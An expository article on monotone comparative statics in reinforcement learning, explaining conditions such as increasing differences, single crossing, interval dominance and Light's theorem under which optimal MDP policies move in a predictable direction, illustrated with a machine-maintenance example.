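# When optimal policies move in one direction: monotone comparative statics in reinforcement learning

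## Reward changes, constraint changes and the question of direction

Comparative statics is the study of how the solution to an optimisation problem changes when the problem changes, such as when a price rises or a regulator forbids an option. Economists developed it to predict the behaviour of firms and consumers. Monotone comparative statics is the branch that seeks to predict only the direction of the change, using weak assumptions. The same question arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A designer who adds a bonus, raises a penalty or forbids an action usually expects the agent's behaviour to move a certain way. That direction is mathematically guaranteed in some cases, but in others the best behaviour moves the opposite way.

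### The decision process

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a from the set permitted in that state, and collects a reward r(s, a). The next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

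Two functions describe what the agent can achieve. The value function V(s) is the highest expected discounted reward obtainable from state s. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a now and acting optimally ever after. The Bellman equation ties them together:

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The optimal actions in a state are the ones at which Q equals V. So although the agent faces an endless sequence of decisions, its problem in any one state is to choose the action that maximises Q, and we can use methods from one-shot problems to analyse that choice.

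In the example used throughout, an agent maintains a machine that is either good or poor. A good machine earns 4 per period and a poor one earns nothing. In each state the agent chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which costs 0, 1 or 3 respectively. The machine is then good in the next period with probability 0, ½ or 1, whatever its current condition. The owner also pays the agent θ, the reward parameter, for each unit of effort. The discount factor γ is ½.

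Costs and repair chances are the same in both states, so a good machine is always worth exactly 4 more than a poor one. Each unit of effort raises the chance of a good machine by ½, which is worth ½ × ½ × 4 = 1 in discounted terms. The first unit of effort costs 1 and the second costs 2. Adding the payment θ, the first unit is worth its cost once θ reaches 0, and the second once θ reaches 1. The values of Q for a poor machine are:

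| θ | effort 0 | effort 1 | effort 2 | optimal efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | {0, 1} |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | {1} |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | {1, 2} |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | {2} |

For a good machine every entry is 4 higher and the optimal efforts are the same.

V and Q look ahead from one state. To add up behaviour over the whole run one needs the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits each state-action pair:

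x(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^t 1{s_t = s, a_t = a} ], summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

If the agent starts with a poor machine and always chooses effort 1, its policy has an occupancy of 1.5 for "poor, effort 1" and 0.5 for "good, effort 1". At θ = 1 those pairs earn 0 and 4, so the expected discounted reward is 1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which agrees with the table. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, use the same definition and write the agent's problem as a linear programme that maximises the sum of reward times occupancy, subject to a constraint that balances the flow into and out of each state. Every occupancy measure that satisfies the constraint belongs to some policy, so the agent can search over occupancies instead of policies. This formulation has the advantage of hiding the recursive structure of the expected return, according to *The Geometry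 of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Some works, including *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), multiply the measure by 1 − γ, which turns the two occupancies above into 0.75 and 0.25, a probability distribution. The unscaled measure is more convenient for totals, such as the 2 discounted units of effort in this example.

### The order comes first

As θ increases from below 0 to above 1, the optimal effort goes from 0 to 1 to 2. Whether the optimal action moves in one direction depends on how we order the actions. If we use the natural order, by amount of effort, it rises throughout. But suppose we rank the actions by how unpredictable they leave the machine. Effort 1 ranks highest because its result is a coin toss, while efforts 0 and 2 tie for lowest because their results are certain. In this order, the optimal action rises and then falls.

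Many action sets have no obvious order. *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2019) shows when options can be ordered so that the set of optimal choices rises with the parameter, whatever menu the options come from. Setting aside duplicates, meaning options with the same payoff at every parameter value, such an order exists if and only if, for every pair of options, the sign of the difference between their payoffs changes in at most one direction as the parameter rises. This order is derived from the payoffs, so it need not match the one the designer had in mind, such as "more cautious" or "more effort".

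The condition can also be hard to meet. An action in an MDP is in effect a lottery over next states, and Kartik and colleagues mainly study lotteries. They find that if an agent's loss is some power of the distance between the outcome and the agent's ideal point, and any lottery may be available, the condition holds only when that power is two.

### Ties and the strong set order

Even with an order, ties cause difficulty. At θ = 0, efforts 0 and 1 are equally good. Suppose the owner adds a payment of 1 per period regardless of effort. The payment doesn't change how the efforts compare, but a solver that breaks ties arbitrarily might return effort 1 before the payment and effort 0 after it. Anyone who looked only at the solver's output would conclude that the payment had made the agent lazier.

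One remedy is to follow a fixed member of the set of optimal actions. Light (2020), in *Stochastic Comparative Statics in Markov Decision Processes*, takes the largest optimal action in each state as the policy. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, tracks both the largest and the smallest. The more general remedy is to compare whole sets, and the usual way to do so is the strong set order. One set is higher than another if, for any pair with one element from each, the larger of the two lies in the higher set and the smaller in the lower. For example:

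- {1, 2} is higher than {0, 1}.
- {1, 2} is not higher than {0, 2}: take 1 from the first set and 2 from the second, and the smaller of them, 1, is missing from {0, 2}.

*Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* (Sarver, 2023) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to read. Whenever an element of the supposedly lower set exceeds an element of the supposedly higher one, both elements must belong to both sets. For optimal actions, this means that any apparent reversal is harmless, because both actions are optimal before and after the change. For sets with one element, the strong set order is the ordinary order on numbers.

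When one set is higher than another, its smallest and largest elements are at least as large as those of the other set. The converse fails. In the second example, going from {0, 2} to {1, 2} raises the smallest element and leaves the largest unchanged, but the sets are not ordered. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, call one set completely lower than another if no element of the first exceeds any element of the second. Under this stricter relation, the selected element cannot fall, however ties are broken. The optimal sets in the table rise in this stricter sense from each row to the next.

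### Why not differentiate?

The textbook method for finding a direction is calculus. Let f(x, t) be the payoff from choice x at parameter t. Sarver lists what the method needs: a solution exists for every t, f is twice continuously differentiable, f is strictly concave in x, and the solution lies in the interior of the permitted range. The optimum x*(t) then satisfies the first-order condition f_x = 0. Differentiating that condition with respect to t gives

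x*′(t) = − f_xt / f_xx.

Concavity makes f_xx negative, so the optimum rises with the parameter exactly when f_xt is positive, meaning that a higher parameter raises the marginal payoff of the choice.

The machine meets almost none of these requirements. Effort has only three levels, so we cannot differentiate with respect to it, and the best effort is often 0 or 2, at the edge of the range. Making effort continuous would not solve every problem. The value of a poor machine is 2 × max(0, θ, 2θ − 1), which has kinks at θ = 0 and θ = 1, where the optimal effort changes. Q for the preceding decision depends on values like this one, so the agent's later choices can make Q kinked or non-concave.

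Without concavity, the formula can give the wrong sign. At a point where f_x = 0 but f_xx is positive, it gives a negative response to a parameter that raises the marginal payoff. As Sarver explains, such a point is not a maximum, and the true maximisers can still be moving up. His example is a monopolist whose marginal cost falls. To use calculus, one has to make the profit function concave, usually by assuming that the demand curve is itself concave, which is not very realistic. Yet the sign of the response depends only on the cost function. The order-based method reaches the same conclusion, that output does not fall, with no restriction on demand, but unlike the derivative it does not give the size of the response.

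The method goes back to Donald Topkis, whose 1978 paper *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* gave general conditions under which optimal solutions rise with a parameter that may affect both the objective and the constraint set. (A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound; the three effort levels form a simple one.) His conditions compare differences in payoff, so they depend on the scale used to measure it. In *Monotone Comparative Statics* (1994), Milgrom and Shannon found a necessary and sufficient condition for the solution set to be monotone that uses only the ranking of the choices. Most later work, including the comment by Amir and Rietzke, starts from their theorem.

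### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"The optimal policy is monotone" can mean several things, and a theorem about one may imply nothing about the others. All of them concern the exact optimum, which a trained policy may not reach.

Monotonicity in the state concerns how the optimal action varies across the states of a fixed MDP. Krishnamurthy gives conditions under which the optimal action rises with the state. With two actions, such a policy is a single threshold, which is far easier to find than an unrestricted policy. In the machine case, effort does not vary with the state. If a good machine instead never breaks down, then at θ = 0 the agent makes an effort of 1 on a poor machine and none on a good one. Effort now falls as the state improves, though it still rises with θ in both states. Light's sufficient conditions for the optimal action to rise with a reward parameter include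 conditions that also make it rise with the state, but this variant shows that the first can happen without the second.

When the reward parameter θ changes, the response at a given state is the change in the optimal action there. The total response is the change in the expected discounted amount of effort over the whole run, which also depends on how the new policy changes the states the agent visits. Light notes that a higher discount factor may raise the optimal action in every fixed state, but that it is still unclear whether future actions rise, because the agent will face other states by then. In maintenance, the two responses can move in opposite directions. If good machines become more profitable, an agent may repair a poor one more thoroughly each time, and then need to repair it so much less often that its total effort falls.

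Amir and Rietzke describe an optimisation problem as a pair, a set of choices and an objective, which separates a restriction on choices from a change in reward. Removing a choice can make the set lower, higher or neither in the strong set order. If the original set is {0, 1, 2}, banning effort 2 leaves the lower set {0, 1}, and banning effort 0 leaves the higher set {1, 2}. Banning effort 1 leaves {0, 2}, which is neither, and the agent's response then depends on θ. At θ = 0.4 it drops from effort 1 to effort 0, and at θ = 0.6 it jumps to effort 2. Quah notes in *Comparative Statics with Concave and Supermodular Functions* that for some problems in consumer theory, no order both expresses the desired comparison and ranks the constraint sets.

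In an MDP, a ban that applies in every state also lowers the value of future states, so it can change Q as well as the set of actions over which the agent maximises Q. In the machine case, the ban lowers the value of both states equally, so the comparison between efforts does not change.

**How does the achieved value vary?** This is the easiest of the four questions to answer, and it needs no order on the actions. If no reward falls, V cannot fall, because the agent could keep its old policy and earn at least as much. If the permitted set shrinks, V cannot rise, because every remaining policy was available before. Krishnamurthy proves a less obvious result of this kind, which uses an ordering of two MDPs' transition probabilities to rank their optimal costs without solving either MDP.

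None of this carries over to actions. Banning effort 1 lowers the value of a poor machine from 0.8 to 0 at θ = 0.4, and from 1.2 to 0.4 at θ = 0.6. The loss is 0.8 both times, but effort goes down in one case and up in the other.

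## Increasing differences, single crossing and interval dominance

The direction in which an optimal action moves depends on the differences between payoffs, not on their levels. Economists use three conditions on these differences, from strongest to weakest: increasing differences, single crossing and interval dominance. They are easiest to see in a single decision, where an agent chooses an action x from a set X of numbers and receives a payoff f(x, t), where t is the reward parameter. In an MDP, f can be Q in a fixed state, if we already know how Q, which includes future rewards, varies with t.

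### Increasing differences and Topkis's theorem

Take a lower action x and a higher action x′, and write the gain from choosing the higher one as

D(t) = f(x′, t) − f(x, t).

The function f has increasing differences if, for every such pair of actions, D(t′) ≥ D(t) whenever t′ is above t.

Increasing differences means that the gain from a higher action over a lower one does not shrink as the parameter rises. In the machine example, the gain from the first unit of effort is θ and the gain from the second is θ − 1. Both rise with θ, so their sum, the gain from moving from effort 0 to effort 2, rises too. Because gains add up in this way, we only need to check neighbouring actions. If f is smooth, the condition is that the cross-derivative f_xt from the calculus method is never negative.

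Topkis's theorem is that if f has increasing differences, the set of optimal actions rises with t in the strong set order. Sarver gives a proof of a few lines. Let x be optimal at t and x′ be optimal at a higher value t′, and suppose that the choice seems to have gone the wrong way, so that x > x′. Then

0 ≤ f(x, t) − f(x′, t) ≤ f(x, t′) − f(x′, t′) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because x is optimal at t, the middle one follows from increasing differences, and the last holds because x′ is optimal at t′. Both differences must therefore be zero, so x and x′ are tied at both parameter values and the reversal comes only from how ties are broken. If the gains strictly increase, as they do in the machine example, the middle inequality is strict, which is a contradiction, so even this reversal cannot happen.

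The proof compares only x and x′, so it doesn't matter how many other actions there are, how far apart they lie or whether the payoff jumps between them. Sarver's example is a firm that pays a fixed cost only if it produces something. Its profit has increasing differences exactly when neither the fixed cost nor the marginal cost rises with t. The condition rightly fails if a new technology lowers the marginal cost but raises the fixed cost, because the firm may then prefer to close.

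Any part of the payoff that depends on the action alone cancels out of the increasing differences condition. If a designer pays t per unit of the action, then f(x, t) = tx + g(x) has increasing differences for any g. The designer can therefore predict which way a change in t moves this one decision without knowing g, the agent's own payoff from the action.

### Single crossing

Suppose there are two actions, and the gain from the higher one is 5 at a low value of the parameter and 1 at a high value. Increasing differences fail, but the higher action is the best choice both times. What matters for the choice is the sign of the gain, and the single-crossing condition restricts only the sign. For every x′ > x and t′ > t,

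f(x′, t) ≥ f(x, t) implies f(x′, t′) ≥ f(x, t′), and

f(x′, t) > f(x, t) implies f(x′, t′) > f(x, t′).

Under single crossing, the gain from the higher action can cross zero at most once as t rises, and only from below, though it may stay at zero over a range of t. Increasing differences imply single crossing, since a gain that never falls as t rises cannot change from positive to negative.

Both implications are needed because actions can tie. A gain that falls from 0 to −1 violates the implication with weak inequalities, and the optimal set shrinks from both actions to the lower one. A gain that falls from 1 to 0 violates the strict implication, and the optimal set expands from the higher action to both. Neither change is a rise in the strong set order. Kukushkin (2009), in *Another characterization of quasisupermodularity*, matches each implication to half of that order. For any two actions,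 one from each optimal set, the weak implication guarantees that the larger belongs to the higher set, and the strict implication guarantees that the smaller belongs to the lower set.

Single crossing depends only on how the agent ranks the actions at each value of t, so we can rescale the payoffs, even differently at different values of t, as long as the ranking stays the same. In the example, dividing the payoffs at the low value by 5 makes the gain 1 at both values, so increasing differences hold. Sarver recommends looking for such a transformation to check single crossing in practice. In his example, a seller with unit cost c chooses a price p, and demand is p^(−α). The profit p^(−α)(p − c) has neither increasing nor decreasing differences in p and α. Its logarithm is −α log p + log(p − c), in which a higher α always lowers the gain from a higher price. So the best price falls as demand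 becomes more elastic. The transformation must not depend on the action, because dividing by p, for example, could change which price is best.

The drawback of this flexibility is that single crossing may fail when another payoff is added. If the higher action also reduces the payoff by 3 at every value of t, the gains of 5 and 1 become 2 and −2, and the agent switches to the lower action.

### What the Milgrom-Shannon theorem ranges over

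Milgrom and Shannon showed that single crossing is necessary as well as sufficient, in a particular sense. For one ordered action, their theorem is:

*The set of optimal actions in S rises with t in the strong set order for every permitted set S ⊆ X if and only if f satisfies single crossing.*

Their full theorem also covers actions with several components, for which it requires a further condition called quasi-supermodularity. Every function of a single ordered action meets that condition.

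To prove the "if" part, suppose as before that x is optimal at t and x′ is optimal at t′, with x > x′. Since f(x, t) ≥ f(x′, t), single crossing gives f(x, t′) ≥ f(x′, t′), so x is also optimal at t′. If x were strictly better than x′ at t, it would also be strictly better at t′, and x′ could not be optimal there. So x and x′ are tied at t, and both are optimal at t and t′.

For the "only if" part, suppose single crossing fails for some pair of actions. Then the optimal set fails to rise when S consists of just that pair. Kukushkin states that single crossing holds if and only if the optimal set rises on every menu of two comparable actions.

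Single crossing is necessary for the optimum to rise on every permitted set. On one fixed menu it is sufficient but not necessary, and Kukushkin remarks that a single problem may be monotone just "by accident". So an agent's choice may rise with the parameter on its full menu even when single crossing fails. The failure means only that the prediction would be wrong for some pair of actions if the agent had to choose between those two.

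### Interval dominance

Suppose actions 0, 1 and 2 have payoffs (0, 3, 1) at a low value of the parameter and (2, 3, 1) at a high value. Action 2 has a higher payoff than action 0 at the low value but a lower one at the high value, so single crossing fails. Action 1 is still the best choice at both values, so as long as it is available, the agent's ranking of actions 0 and 2 doesn't affect its behaviour.

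Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, use this idea to weaken single crossing. Interval dominance consists of the same two implications, but they need to hold only for pairs x′ > x where

f(x′, t) ≥ f(z, t) for every action z in X with x ≤ z ≤ x′.

In other words, the higher action must be at least as good at t as every action between the two. In the example, action 1 beats action 2, so neither the pair 0 and 2 nor the pair 1 and 2 qualifies. Only the pair 0 and 1 remains, and action 1 is better at both values, so interval dominance holds.

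The corresponding theorem covers only intervals of actions. An interval of X contains every action in X that lies between any two of its members, so {0, 1} and {1, 2} are intervals of {0, 1, 2}, but {0, 2} is not. Quah and Strulovici prove that under interval dominance the optimal set rises on every interval of X. The converse also holds if a best action exists between any two given actions, which is always true when there are finitely many actions. Removing action 1 from the example leaves {0, 2}, which is not an interval, and the agent's choice then falls from 2 to 0. A designer who knows only that interval dominance holds on the full menu therefore cannot rely on it after deleting an action from the middle, whereas single crossing carries over to every smaller menu.

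Even interval dominance is not necessary for the optimum to rise on one given menu. Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process*, calls it necessary and sufficient for a rising optimal action, but this is true only if the optimum must rise on every interval. In the last row of the table below, interval dominance fails but the optimum stays at 0. If the agent could choose only between actions 1 and 2, which form an interval, its choice would fall.

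| Payoffs at the low value | Payoffs at the high value | Increasing differences | Single crossing | Interval dominance | Optimal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1) | (1, 2, 2) | yes | yes | yes | {0, 1}, then {1, 2} |
| (0, 5) | (0, 1) | no | yes | yes | {1} both times |
| (0, 3, 1) | (2, 3, 1) | no | no | yes | {1} both times |
| (3, 0, 1) | (3, 1, 0) | no | no | no | {0} both times |

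The payoffs in the first row are those of a poor machine at θ = 0 and θ = 1.

Interval dominance often holds without single crossing when each payoff function has one peak. If payoffs rise strictly up to the peak and fall strictly after it, interval dominance holds whenever the peak moves up, even if points on opposite sides of the peak change rank. Quah and Strulovici's example is a firm that chooses its capacity and sells at a price of 1. Suppose capacity costs 0.2 per unit. When demand is low, the firm can sell 10 units, with no further production cost. When demand is high, it can sell 12, but each costs 0.7 to produce. The best capacity therefore rises from 10 to 12. A capacity of 20 is better than one of 7 when demand is low (a profit of 6 against 5.6) but worse when demand is high (a loss of 0.4 against a profit of 0.7). This reversal violates single crossing, but it doesn't affect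 the firm's choice because neither capacity is optimal in either state.

### A test using neighbouring actions

Checking interval dominance pair by pair is tedious. Quah and Strulovici give a sufficient condition in terms of derivatives, and Krishnamurthy uses a version for finite lists of actions. Write Δf(x, t) for the gain from moving one step up from action x. For each t′ > t, the test is whether there are positive numbers α(x), which do not fall as x rises, such that

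Δf(x, t′) ≥ α(x) Δf(x, t) for every x.

When α equals 1 everywhere, the condition is increasing differences. When α is some other constant, the condition implies single crossing, because multiplying all gains by the same number only rescales them. If α rises with x, the condition still implies interval dominance. When x′ is the best action on an interval, the gains from any starting point in that interval up to x′ have a non-negative sum, so giving more weight to the later steps cannot make the total negative.

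In the three-action example, the one-step gains are 3 and −2 at the low value and 1 and −2 at the high value. The step from 0 to 1 requires α ≤ 1/3, and the step from 1 to 2 requires α ≥ 1. No constant α meets both requirements, but an α that equals 1/3 on the lower step and 1 on the upper step does.

The best action can fall even if each one-step gain keeps its sign. Suppose the payoffs to actions 0, 1 and 2 change from (0, −1, 1) to (0, −5, −3). The step from 0 to 1 is a loss both times and the step from 1 to 2 is a gain both times, yet the best action drops from 2 to 0. Here α would have to fall from at least 5 on the lower step to at most 1 on the upper one.

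Quah and Strulovici apply the derivative test to optimal stopping, where an agent receives a stream of rewards, some of them negative, and chooses when to stop for good. Suppose the rewards are 2 now and −3 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.5, collecting nothing is worth 0, stopping after the first reward is worth 2, and staying for both is worth 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, these values are 0, 2 and −0.7. Only the less patient agent prefers both rewards to neither, so single crossing fails.

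Interval dominance does hold, however, for every stream of rewards. Raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the gain from a step t periods ahead by 1.8^t. This multiplier grows with the stopping time, so it can serve as α. The optimal stopping time therefore never falls when the agent becomes more patient. A proof could not rely on concavity, because the value of stopping at each date may have many local peaks. Changing the discount factor leaves these peaks at the same dates but can change which one is highest.

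### Comparing two rewards

A designer who replaces one reward function with another wants to compare the agent's behaviour before and after the change. There may be no natural parameter that links the two functions, and even if there is, the agent's behaviour at intermediate values doesn't matter. In a comment published in *Econometrica* in July 2025, Amir and Rietzke study this kind of comparison, either for one decision maker under two regimes or for two decision makers with related objectives.

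Single crossing can be defined directly for a pair of payoff functions, f⁰ before the change and f¹ after it. The function f¹ dominates f⁰ if, whenever a higher action is at least as good as a lower one under f⁰, it is also at least as good under f¹, and whenever it is strictly better under f⁰, it is also strictly better under f¹. Suppose a designer tries four rewards in turn, and the gain from choosing the higher of two actions over the lower is −1, 2, −1 and 3. Single crossing fails over the whole series, and the agent's choice goes up, down and up again. But the last reward dominates the first, so the choice under the last is at least as high as under the first.

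The strict version requires that whenever a higher action is at least as good as a lower one under f⁰, it is strictly better under f¹. Every action that is optimal under f⁰ is then at or below every action that is optimal under f¹, so tie-breaking cannot make the chosen action appear to fall.

For a single ordered action, the basic comparison is not really new, because it follows from the Milgrom-Shannon theorem when the parameter takes just two values. Amir and Rietzke weaken the requirements for actions with several components. In that case, the older theorem requires both payoff functions to be quasi-supermodular, which means roughly that if raising some components increases the payoff, it still does so when the others are higher. Amir and Rietzke require this of only one function, which can be either of the two payoff functions or a third that lies between them in the single-crossing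 order.

Their leading example compares a tax on an activity with a subsidy for it. The payoff without either policy lies between the payoffs with them, so only that payoff has to be quasi-supermodular, provided that the taxed or subsidised quantity increases with every component of the action. A designer could similarly compare a penalty on a feature with a bonus for it, using the original reward as the middle case.

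### Are the conditions too strong?

A common objection to this theory is that its sufficient conditions often fail in realistic problems. Krishnamurthy raises this objection to supermodularity, which is the same as increasing differences when the action and the parameter are both single numbers. The textbook results for MDPs require supermodularity of both the rewards and the transition probabilities, with the state as the parameter. He points out that supermodularity rarely holds for sigmoidal rewards, which are convex at first and then concave. Such rewards arise in prospect theory, a model of how people value gains and losses.

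Single crossing is a strong condition, but no weaker one guarantees that the optimum rises on every possible menu, which is a strong prediction. Weaker conditions can be enough for weaker predictions, such as those that cover only intervals of actions or only two rewards.

The weaker conditions are harder to combine with other payoffs, though. Quah and Strulovici propose a compromise called conditional increasing differences, which requires the gain not to shrink, but only for the pairs of actions that matter for interval dominance. If the benefits of an action satisfy this condition, the optimum still rises after subtracting any penalty that increases with the action. The stopping problem satisfies it, so an agent that is also penalized for running longer will still not stop earlier when it becomes more patient, provided the penalty doesn't depend on the discount factor. If the penalty may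 rise or fall with the action, only full increasing differences will guarantee the result.

Other papers relax different assumptions. Athey's *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (1998) considers payoffs that, like Q, are averages over uncertain outcomes. It characterises minimal pairs of assumptions, one about the payoff function and one about the probabilities, so that a modeller who knows more about one can assume less about the other. Che, Kim and Kojima's *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (2026) keeps the core results while replacing the requirement that the set of choices form a lattice with a weaker property. The lattice requirement rules out some problems with several dimensions, including games with mixed strategies. Relaxing it makes no difference for a single ordered action, since any set of numbers is a lattice.

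The complaint that the conditions are hard to check is more difficult to answer. With n actions and two parameter values, checking single crossing in full means comparing n(n − 1)/2 pairs of actions. Checking only neighbouring pairs isn't enough. In the example with payoffs (0, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 1), both neighbouring pairs pass but the outer pair fails. But anyone who has all these payoffs can look up the best action at each parameter value, which takes far less work and gives the size of the change as well as its direction.

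The conditions are therefore most useful when the designer knows the form of the payoffs but not their values. Examples are a monopolist with an unknown demand curve and a stopping problem with an arbitrary stream of rewards.

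## When the conditions carry over to a sequence of decisions

In an MDP the agent maximises Q, and only part of Q comes directly from the reward. In state s, the gain from a higher action a′ over a lower action a is

Q(s, a′, θ) − Q(s, a, θ) = [r(s, a′, θ) − r(s, a, θ)] + γ Σ [p(s′ | s, a′) − p(s′ | s, a)] V(s′, θ).

The first term is today's gain and the second is the future gain, which depends on θ because V does. In the original machine example, a good machine was worth 4 more than a poor one at every θ, so the future gain did not change with θ and today's gain alone determined the direction. Usually a change in θ also changes how much better one state is than another, and this may move the agent's choice in the opposite direction.

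### Why single crossing gets lost

Single crossing can fail when another payoff is added, and in an MDP the future payoff is added to today's reward. If today's gain from choosing the higher action over the lower one falls from 5 to 1 as θ rises, while the future gain stays at −2, the total gain falls from 3 to −1 and the agent switches to the lower action.

Sums like this one occur at every step when we solve an MDP. The standard method, value iteration, starts from V₀ = 0 and repeatedly computes

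Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′) ].

Vₙ is the best achievable value with n periods left, and it converges to V as n grows. Each pass computes Vₙ from Vₙ₋₁ by averaging Vₙ₋₁ over the next states, discounting the average, adding the reward and taking the maximum over actions. Smith and McCardle (2002), in *Structural Properties of Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, ask which properties of the rewards the value function inherits. A property survives the averaging and adding at every discount factor only if every non-negative weighted sum of functions with the property also has it. Functions that increase with the state, convex functions and supermodular functions meet this condition, but single-crossing functions do not.

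Dziewulski and Quah (2016), in *Supermodular value functions and supermodular correspondences*, prove that maximising over some of the variables preserves quasi-supermodularity, the companion of single crossing for choices with several components. The problem therefore comes from adding payoffs. They also show that the value function can keep full supermodularity when the payoff has only single crossing between the action and the other variables, provided that the payoff is supermodular in those other variables and the same actions are available everywhere. This lets them relax the usual assumptions in some dynamic problems, but most theorems about MDPs assume increasing differences throughout.

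### A policy that rises with the state

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns the state of a fixed MDP, and proofs of results about rewards are modeled on its proof. The theorem needs a way to rank distributions over next states, usually first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold z, it gives at least as large a probability of landing at or above z. Equivalently, every function that rises with the state has at least as high an average under the dominant distribution.

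Krishnamurthy's tutorial gives the textbook conditions in terms of costs. For rewards, they are:

1. For each action, the reward rises with the state.
2. For each action, a higher current state leads to a higher distribution of next states.
3. The reward has increasing differences in the state and the action.
4. For every threshold z, the probability of landing at or above z has increasing differences in the state and the action.

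Under these conditions, some optimal policy rises with the state. ("Rises" here includes staying level.)

The proof first shows that V never falls as the state rises. This is true of V₀ because it is constant. If it is true of Vₙ, condition 2 implies that the average of Vₙ over next states never falls as the current state rises. Adding the reward preserves this property by condition 1, and so does taking the maximum of several functions that have it. The property therefore holds for every Vₙ, and so for V.

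The second step is to show that Q has increasing differences in the state and the action. The reward has them by condition 3. For the future term, we can treat V as a step function that rises at certain thresholds. Its expected value is then a constant plus the sum of the probabilities of reaching each threshold, each weighted by the size of the step there. These weights are non-negative because V is increasing, and each probability has increasing differences by condition 4, so the sum has them too. Applying Topkis's theorem with the state as the parameter completes the proof.

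This proof uses increasing differences only in its second step. Each pass of value iteration has to preserve only the property that V rises with the state, whereas a theorem about reward parameters requires it to preserve more than that.

### Light's theorem

Light's theorem covers changes in a reward parameter and in the discount factor. For states and actions that are single numbers, it makes these assumptions:

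- **Rewards.** The reward rises with the state and has increasing differences in the state and the action.
- **Transitions.** For every threshold z, the probability of landing at or above z rises with both the state and the action, and has increasing differences in the two.
- **Permitted actions.** A higher state permits every action that a lower state permits, and the permitted set rises with the state in the strong set order.

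The theorem has two parts:

*(i) If the discount factor rises, the largest optimal action does not fall in any state, and the expected action does not fall in any period, whatever the starting state.*

*(ii) The same holds if a reward parameter θ rises, provided that the reward has increasing differences in the action and θ, and in the state and θ.*

Compared with the textbook conditions, the main new assumption about transitions is that higher actions lead to higher states. Suppose that after n passes the value function Vₙ has increasing differences in the state and θ, meaning that a rise in θ increases the value of high states by at least as much as that of low states. A higher action makes high states more likely, so the future gain from choosing it rises with θ. Today's gain also rises, because the reward has increasing differences in the action and θ. The optimal action therefore rises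 with θ.

The argument continues only if Vₙ₊₁ also has increasing differences in the state and θ. For each fixed action, this property follows from the assumption about the state and θ, since a higher state also leads to higher next states. But the agent's choice of action depends on both the state and θ, and taking the maximum over actions can break the property.

Suppose one action pays 2 in a good state and 0 in a poor one, whatever the value of θ, while a second action pays 2θ in either state. For each action separately, θ doesn't change the advantage of being in the good state. But the best available payoff at θ = 0 is 2 in the good state and 0 in the poor one, while at θ = 1 it is 2 in both. Raising θ from 0 to 1 therefore removes the good state's advantage and makes an earlier action that leads there less attractive. The second action's gain over the first is 2θ in the poor state but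 only 2θ − 2 in the good one, which violates increasing differences in the state and the action. Light's assumption about these differences rules such cases out, although it seems unrelated to θ at first.

The remaining assumptions have smaller roles. Rewards that rise with the state make V rise with the state too, so the staircase argument applies. The assumption about permitted actions ensures that, for any pair of high and low states, the larger of their two chosen actions is permitted in the high state and the smaller in the low state.

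Common changes to a reward satisfy some of the assumptions automatically. If the designer adds θ per unit of the action, the reward has increasing differences in the action and θ, and the added term is the same in every state. If the designer instead adds θ times a feature of the state, that feature must increase with the state. Both changes still require the assumptions about the rest of the reward and the transitions. So, unlike in a single decision, the designer cannot predict the response at a given state without knowing something about the rest of the agent's reward.

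### Why future actions rise too

A higher θ changes the states that the agent visits. In Light's theorem, expected future actions still rise with θ because the optimal action also rises with the state, and transitions rise with both the state and the action.

If two agents start in the same state, the one with the higher θ takes an action at least as high, so its distribution over states in the next period is at least as high. Its later actions also tend to be higher, both because it tends to be in higher states, where the optimal action is higher, and because in any given state it chooses at least as high an action as the other agent would. These higher states and actions lead to higher states in the following period, and the process repeats in every later period.

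When θ rises, the expected action rises in every period, so its discounted sum rises too. The total response has the same sign as the response at each state. Light's assumptions make the optimal action rise with the state, which rules out the earlier maintenance case, where more thorough repairs reduce total effort.

### A two-period example

A variant of the machine example shows the theorem at work when the value of a good machine depends on the parameter. Let θ now be the price of the machine's output. A poor machine earns nothing. A good machine earns θ, or 2θ if the agent maintains it. Maintenance costs 2 in either state. The chance that the machine is good in the next period is:

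| | no maintenance | maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| poor machine | 0 | ½ |
| good machine | ½ | 1 |

There are two periods and the discount factor is ½.

All the assumptions hold. A good machine earns at least as much as a poor one under either action. The immediate gain from maintenance is −2 on a poor machine and θ − 2 on a good one, so it rises with the state and never falls as θ rises. The extra income from a good machine is θ without maintenance and 2θ with it, and both amounts rise with θ. Maintenance and a good current machine each raise the chance of a good machine in the next period, and maintenance adds ½ to that chance in both states. The same two actions are always available.

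In the last period the agent never maintains a poor machine, which is worth 0. It maintains a good one if θ is at least 2, so a good machine is worth the larger of θ and 2θ − 2. In the first period, maintenance has a future gain of ½ × ½ times that value. The total gains from maintenance in the first period are:

| θ | value of a good machine in the last period | gain from maintaining a poor machine | gain from maintaining a good machine | machines maintained |
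|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.75 | −0.75 | neither |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 2 | good only |
| 6 | 10 | 0.5 | 6.5 | both |

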